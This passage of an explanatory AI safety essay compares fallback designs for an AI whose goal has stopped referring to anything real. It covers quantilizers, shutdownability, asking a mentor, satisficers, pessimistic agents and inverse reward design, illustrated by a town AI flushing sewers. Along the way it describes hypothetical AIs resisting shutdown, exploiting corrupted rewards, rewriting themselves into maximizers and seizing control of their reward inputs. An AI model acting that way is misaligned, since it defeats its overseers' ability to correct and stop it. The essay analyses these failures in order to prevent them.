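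It also matters that the agent samples states rather than actions. Suppose one action leads to an honest state with a reward just under 1, and 99 actions lead to a corrupt state with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. An agent that maximizes but sometimes acts at random will nearly always be in the corrupt state, whereas a quantilizer that samples states will choose each state half the time.

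However, this quantilizer gives all qualifying states the same probability, so it has the same weakness as dividing an old action's probability evenly. If four honest states and one corrupt state qualify, it picks the corrupt state one time in five. If a new model divides the corrupt state into six, it picks a corrupt state six times in ten.

Most agents can't collect rewards by staying in one place. For them, Everitt and colleagues use the version that samples among policies with separate sets of rewarding states. It favours policies with larger sets, because the states in a large set are very unlikely to all be corrupt. The guarantee is weaker because agents spend time travelling. Suppose each policy goes round a loop of four states and two of those states give a reward of 1, so the policy averages 0.5. If one of 20 rewarding states is corrupt, the guarantee is 0.5 × 0.95, or about 0.48.

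An experiment tested the idea in a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0, and one, two or four goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9. Empty tiles gave a reward of 0.1. The table shows the average true reward after a million steps, over 100 runs. Q-learning and softmax are standard learning methods that pursue the observed reward, with some randomness.

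| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Softmax | Quantilizer, threshold 0.2 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.77 |

The quantilizers did far better than the other agents in nearly every case. But all three thresholds admit the same tiles, so sampling those tiles evenly would give about 0.45 with one goal tile, 0.6 with two and 0.72 with four. With one goal tile, the results at the higher thresholds are well below 0.45, which suggests the program didn't sample evenly. The experiment also doesn't test the main theorem, which assumes that high rewards are common, because at most five of the 25 tiles had high rewards.

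Results also varied greatly between runs, with standard deviations of 0.32 to 0.45 when there were two or four goal tiles, because an agent that commits to one tile gets either a good reward or almost none. If it drew a new tile every day, its average reward would be the same but its results would vary much less. But if a single visit to the corrupt tile caused permanent harm, an agent with four goal tiles that drew daily would almost certainly cause that harm within a hundred days, while one that drew only once would have a one-in-five chance of causing it.

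## Quantilization compared with stopping, asking and worst-case planning

Instead of quantilizing while it waits for somebody to repair its goal, the town's AI could stop work, copy the officers exactly, ask people what to do, settle for any result that is good enough, or plan for the worst. The table compares these fallbacks. As before, k is the expected hidden cost of an officer's ordinary work.

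| Fallback | What the AI must still know | Guarantee | Main cost to the town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | How to leave its work in a safe state | No harm from further actions | Refuse piles up |
| Imitate | What officers do | Expected hidden cost of k | Every bad habit continues |
| Ask | Whom to ask, and when | Results close to the adviser's | Advisers' time and mistakes |
| Settle for "good enough" | A score and a target | The target, if anything reaches it | Drastic actions may qualify |
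| Assume the worst about the world | A set of theories that includes the true one, and a mentor | Probably no unprecedented disasters | New remedies have to wait for the mentor |
| Assume the worst about the goal | A list of meanings that includes the right one | The best worst case on the list | Anything that one meaning counts against |
| Quantilize | What officers do, and a useful ranking | Expected hidden cost of at most k/q | Bad habits may become 1/q times as common |

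### Stopping

Taylor's rule for when to abstain gives doing nothing a value of zero. That is reasonable before a job begins but not halfway through one. Once Mayhew's crews had raked the deposit loose and shut the gates, water built up in the sewer behind the gates. If the AI stopped sending orders then, nobody would draw the bolts, and sewage might back up into the houses. Opening the gates first would prevent this, but would be a bad idea if the sewer empties above a water company's intake. So even stopping safely requires some knowledge of the world, and the AI has just learned that its knowledge was wrong.

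A partial remedy is for the AI to copy how officers abandon a job. Crews presumably had to break off when tides rose or gates broke, and the AI could sample from what they did then. It would then be stopping safely by imitation, and the same limit on hidden cost would apply.

The AI also has to let people stop it. If it acts only for the unlikely case that miasma exists, it has a reason to resist, because in that case stopping it would leave the miasma in place. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between courses of events that last equally long. Together with other conditions, this implies that the agent ignores how likely it is to be shut down at different times when it chooses what to do. It would then have no reason to use resources to stay switched on. This would make the AI easier to stop, but people would still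 have to choose a safe moment.

### Asking for help

There is a strong theoretical case for asking, even though the Board of Health would have given the AI bad advice in 1849. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which an agent has two untried actions and can't tell which leads to high rewards for ever and which to low rewards for ever. No method of learning can guarantee a good result here without further assumptions, such as a mentor who knows the answer.

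Their agent follows an ordinary learning algorithm most of the time and asks the mentor when its situation is unlike any it has met before. They prove that its average reward approaches the mentor's over a long run, while the proportion of decisions on which it asks falls towards zero. Both results hold even when some mistakes are permanent.

The agent needs a measure of how similar two situations are, and it assumes that what it learned in one applies to similar ones. The town's AI would take that measure from its world model. If it compared sewers by smell, it would treat a sewer that empties above an intake like one that empties below it, and would see no need to ask. The guarantee also only compares the agent with its mentor. An agent that matched John Simon's results perfectly would have no regret in the technical sense, even though it would still be flushing the sewers.

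Learning can also be very slow. Plaut and colleagues give a bound on total regret that grows as T^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2)), where T is the number of decisions and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Halving the bound on average regret takes 16 times as many decisions when n is 1 and about four million times as many when n is 10. A town in an epidemic would have to rely on its advisers for almost the whole epidemic.

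### Settling for good enough

A satisficer accepts any action whose expected score reaches a target. Stuart Armstrong argued in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) that this is less safe than it sounds. A maximizer's expected score is never lower than a satisficer's, so a satisficer able to rewrite itself can easily reach its target by becoming a maximizer.

A reader of the post gave an example where this is the only way. Sally, whose target is an expected nine paperclips, is on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and then ten if she turns down the nine. As a satisficer she would accept the nine, so before the toss she can expect only 8.5. If she were a maximizer, she would hold out for ten and could expect nine, so she rewrites herself as a maximizer. Another reader replied that she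 wouldn't need to if she could choose a whole strategy at the start, but then she would already be acting like a maximizer.

A quantilizer has no target to fall short of. MIRI's reply about whether it would build a maximizer also applies to whether it would become one. A quantilizer will seldom take that step if people seldom take it.

Armstrong's readers also complained that a satisficer's behaviour is undefined when several actions reach the target. If carting refuse and evicting a district would both remove enough miasma, the satisficer may do either. For a quantilizer, the base distribution determines how likely each one is.

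Satisficing gets worse after a referent failure. Suppose the AI's target is to remove 100 units of miasma a day, and its best action would remove 1,000 if miasma existed. Once the AI thinks there is only a one-in-a-million chance that miasma exists, that action removes an expected 0.001 units, and no available action comes near the target. If the AI then takes whichever action comes closest, it becomes a maximizer just as its goal stops making sense. A quantilizer doesn't have this problem, because it can still pick at random from the top tenth of its actions even when all their expected values are low.

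### The pessimistic agent

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, design an agent that assumes the worst about the world. It assigns a probability to each of a large collection of world models and takes the most probable ones until their combined probability exceeds a set level β, such as 95 per cent. It then scores each plan by its expected reward in whichever of those models is worst for that plan, and looks for the plan with the highest score.

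Before acting, the agent decides whether to hand over to a mentor. It randomly draws one world model and one model of the mentor from its beliefs and uses them to estimate how well the mentor would do. The mentor acts if this estimate exceeds the agent's own worst case by more than a random margin, or if that worst case is zero, the lowest possible reward. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of a handover falls to zero.

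Their safety theorem concerns events that have never happened. For any such event, some world model matches the true environment until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever, so nothing observed before the event is evidence against that model. If β is high enough that the agent still considers this model, the agent won't cause the event before the mentor does. Nobody has to describe the event in advance or recognize it.

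The probability that this protection fails is at most (1 − β)/w, where w is the probability the agent initially gave to the model with the zero rewards. If w is one in a million, 99 per cent assurance requires a β of 0.99999999. Letting the mentor act alone for a while at the start can raise w considerably. Even so, in a post introducing the paper, Cohen says it isn't clear how useful the agent would be if it were pessimistic enough for people to be confident it was safe. The full version also takes far too much computation to run.

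The theorem protects only against the first occurrence of a harm, and sewage had been reaching the town's intakes for decades. Unlike a quantilizer's q, it doesn't cap how often the agent repeats a familiar harm. In an example from Cohen and Hutter, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between heads and tails, and heads earns twice the reward. However high β is, the agent ends up choosing heads noticeably more than half the time. This is harmless with coins, but flushing was also common and well rewarded, so the agent could come to do that more often too.

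Pessimism is much better at preventing strange new schemes. Cohen imagines an agent with two theories about its rewards. They may depend on how satisfied its operators are, or on which keys somebody presses on a certain computer. An agent convinced of the second theory might seize power to control the keyboard. A pessimistic agent that takes both theories seriously won't, because a takeover would displease the operators. The town's AI might likewise be unsure whether its rewards depended on miasma or on public health. But if officials had kept rewarding it for flushing while people died, the evidence would favour miasma.

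### Planning for the worst meaning

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) applies worst-case planning to the goal instead. It treats the reward function that designers write down as evidence of what they want. This evidence is reliable only for the situations the designers had in mind, so any other reward function that would have led to similar behaviour in those situations could also be what they want.

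In their experiments, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. The designer tests it on a map of dirt and grass, but the robot then has to cross a map where 5 per cent of the cells are lava. A robot that takes its instructions literally may drive into the lava. A robot using their method infers that the designer could have meant any score for lava, plans for the worst of the scores it sampled, and avoids the lava.

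This worked about as well when the robot had no label for lava and saw only raw sensor readings. It worked much less well when a program first sorted every cell into grass, dirt or target, because some of the lava then counted as target. The result is a reason not to translate everything into the old world model before asking what the designers meant. For example, an AI that first described each sewer by its level of miasma would have lost the information about where the sewer emptied.

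Worst-case planning also needs a reference point. In this example, the AI has two candidate meanings for "miasma" and scores each action by both.

| Action | Stench | Microbes reaching people | Worst case, compared with doing nothing | Worst case, compared with flushing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flush sewers | 10 | −20 | −20 | 0 |
| Cart away refuse | 4 | 2 | 2 | −6 |
| Inspect houses | 1 | 3 | 1 | −9 |
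| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | −10 |

If the AI measures gains and losses from doing nothing, it carts refuse, which is the right answer. If it measures them from flushing, every change is a loss by the stench reading, so it keeps flushing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noticed this sensitivity and tried several reference points. One made the robot tend to stay where it was when it was very unsure. The one that did best compared each plan with what the robot would have done on the designer's original map. They expected the right choice to vary with the situation. In the town, the reference point that did best in their tests would be flushing, which the original instructions favoured.

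Averaging over the two readings avoids the choice of reference point, but the result depends on the probability of each reading. With these scores, the AI flushes if it gives the stench reading more than about a 79 per cent chance. It might well do so, because under this method, as in Armstrong's refactorings, it treats the original instructions as reliable in familiar situations and would therefore count the instruction to flush as evidence against the microbe reading. An AI that plans with a limited sample of candidate readings might then omit the microbe reading.

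The AI can still be too cautious even if the list includes the right meaning. The robot that avoids lava would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer further questions will be essential.

### Risk aversion, and whether quantilizers can be trained

Some recent proposals would make caution part of an AI's preferences. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) recommends training AIs to get less and less value from each additional dollar or unit of computing power, so that an AI with bad goals would be easy to buy off. Its suggested utility for wealth w is 1 − e^(−αw), where α sets the degree of caution. With α at 0.01, an AI would prefer a 51 per cent chance of $394 to a 50 per cent chance of controlling the universe.

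This could be useful whatever the AI's goal is, even one with a failed term, because a cautious AI is less inclined to gamble on seizing the waterworks. But it wouldn't have stopped the flushing, which used few of the AI's resources and posed no obvious risk to the rest.

Developers can realistically train this kind of caution only with small gambles, but it has to hold for enormous ones. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2026) studies whether it does, using Qwen3-8B, a small language model. A fallback trained before a referent failure similarly has to work in conditions that were missing from its training.

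When a reader of Forethought's newsletter brought up quantilizers, one of the proposal's co-authors said that how to train one was "an open problem". Carey's experiments support this view, because networks trained on the best few recordings had very little to learn from. But a quantilizer doesn't have to be trained as a single network, since a separate program can rank an imitator's samples. This also suits a fallback better, because the developer can replace a worthless ranking in an afternoon, whereas a network trained to copy the best flushers needs retraining.

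### Knowing when to switch

A fallback is useful only if the AI switches to it. Armstrong remarked that AIXI would notice nothing special on moving from classical to quantum physics, so even ideal reasoning doesn't trigger the switch by itself, and designers have to add a trigger.

Ebtekar and Cohen modify AIXI so that it can hand over to a mentor. The agent's real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but it believes that a reward of −L is possible, where L is large. It hands over whenever the expected value of its best plan is −1 or below. This happens at any moment that a short computer program could identify as new, because the agent can't rule out that a reward of −L will follow. A referent failure is probably such a moment, because it is so easy to describe.

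But the handover may end before anyone repairs the goal, because the nth step after the discovery takes more bits to describe as n grows. If L is just large enough to guarantee a handover at the first step, making it a thousand times larger extends the guarantee to only about three dozen steps, ignoring constants. After that, the agent may regain its confidence and return to its old goal, so the mentor would have to switch it off or fix the goal before then.

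Some discoveries also don't change what the agent observes. The diamond AI's value terms could go out of date because it finds a better way to represent diamonds, and the town's AI could work out the cause of cholera from death records it had held for months. A trigger based on unfamiliar observations would miss both. Designers would need a second trigger that checks, after every large revision of the AI's world model, whether each value term still has a counterpart in it.

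Neither trigger will detect every failure. The next table gives the limit on expected hidden cost after a referent failure, assuming the AI switches to imitation if it detects the failure and otherwise keeps its usual q.

| Failures detected | Usual q = 0.1 | Usual q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.8k | 20.8k |
| 95% | 1.45k | 5.95k |
| 100% | k | k |

With 80 per cent detection and a usual q of 0.01, replacing imitation with a perfectly harmless fallback would lower the limit only from 20.8k to 20k, because the remaining 20k comes from what the AI does when it detects nothing. This is a reason to use a fairly large q even in normal times.

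A very sensitive trigger can also make the AI hand over control too often. Cohen and colleagues point out that self-driving cars keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets. If the AI handed over control every time it met something new, the town's officers would be running the sewers themselves, and they might start approving its requests without reading them.

### Combining fallbacks

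Combining these rules can make up for the weaknesses of each. When the trigger fires, the AI could bring its current jobs to a safe stop, go back to imitating the officers and ask what they want. Once they confirm a meaning, it could quantilize using that meaning, starting with a large q.

This sequence limits the damage from a wrong answer. Suppose the Board of Health tells the AI in 1849 that "miasma" means the stench. In the earlier table of four actions, officers flush 10 per cent of the time. A maximizer that believed this answer would flush every time, while a 0.5-quantilizer would flush 20 per cent of the time. If harms add up from day to day, ten days of imitation followed by 90 days at q = 0.5 cause at most 190k of harm, compared with 1,000k for a hundred days at q = 0.1.

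People may find it easier to rule out an action than to say what a word should mean. Even a believer in miasma might object to sending sewage into drinking water if the AI asked directly. Suppose flushing has a probability of 0.1 and accounts for 80 per cent of k, and the officers agree to forbid it. The AI removes flushing from its list and divides the remaining probabilities by 0.9. The limit on the harm it can cause falls from k/q to about 0.22k/q. At q = 0.1, that is 2.2 times the officers' original harm instead of ten times.

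The AI could also propose the bans itself. It could drop every action that some candidate meaning scores below doing nothing, then imitate how officers choose among the remaining actions. With the scores in the earlier example, it would drop flushing and keep carting and inspecting. If its candidates didn't include the microbe meaning, it would drop nothing and cause the same harm as the officers. That is much less harm than an AI would cause by planning for the worst case under only the stench and gas meanings, because it would flush every day.

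Ebtekar and Cohen allow the mentor to be either a person or a trusted AI. A quantilizer could therefore take over when the trigger fires at night or nobody answers, and its k/q limit would apply to each decision it made until a person arrived. It would still need a ranking of actions that didn't depend on miasma, and without one it should set q to 1, which reduces it to imitation.
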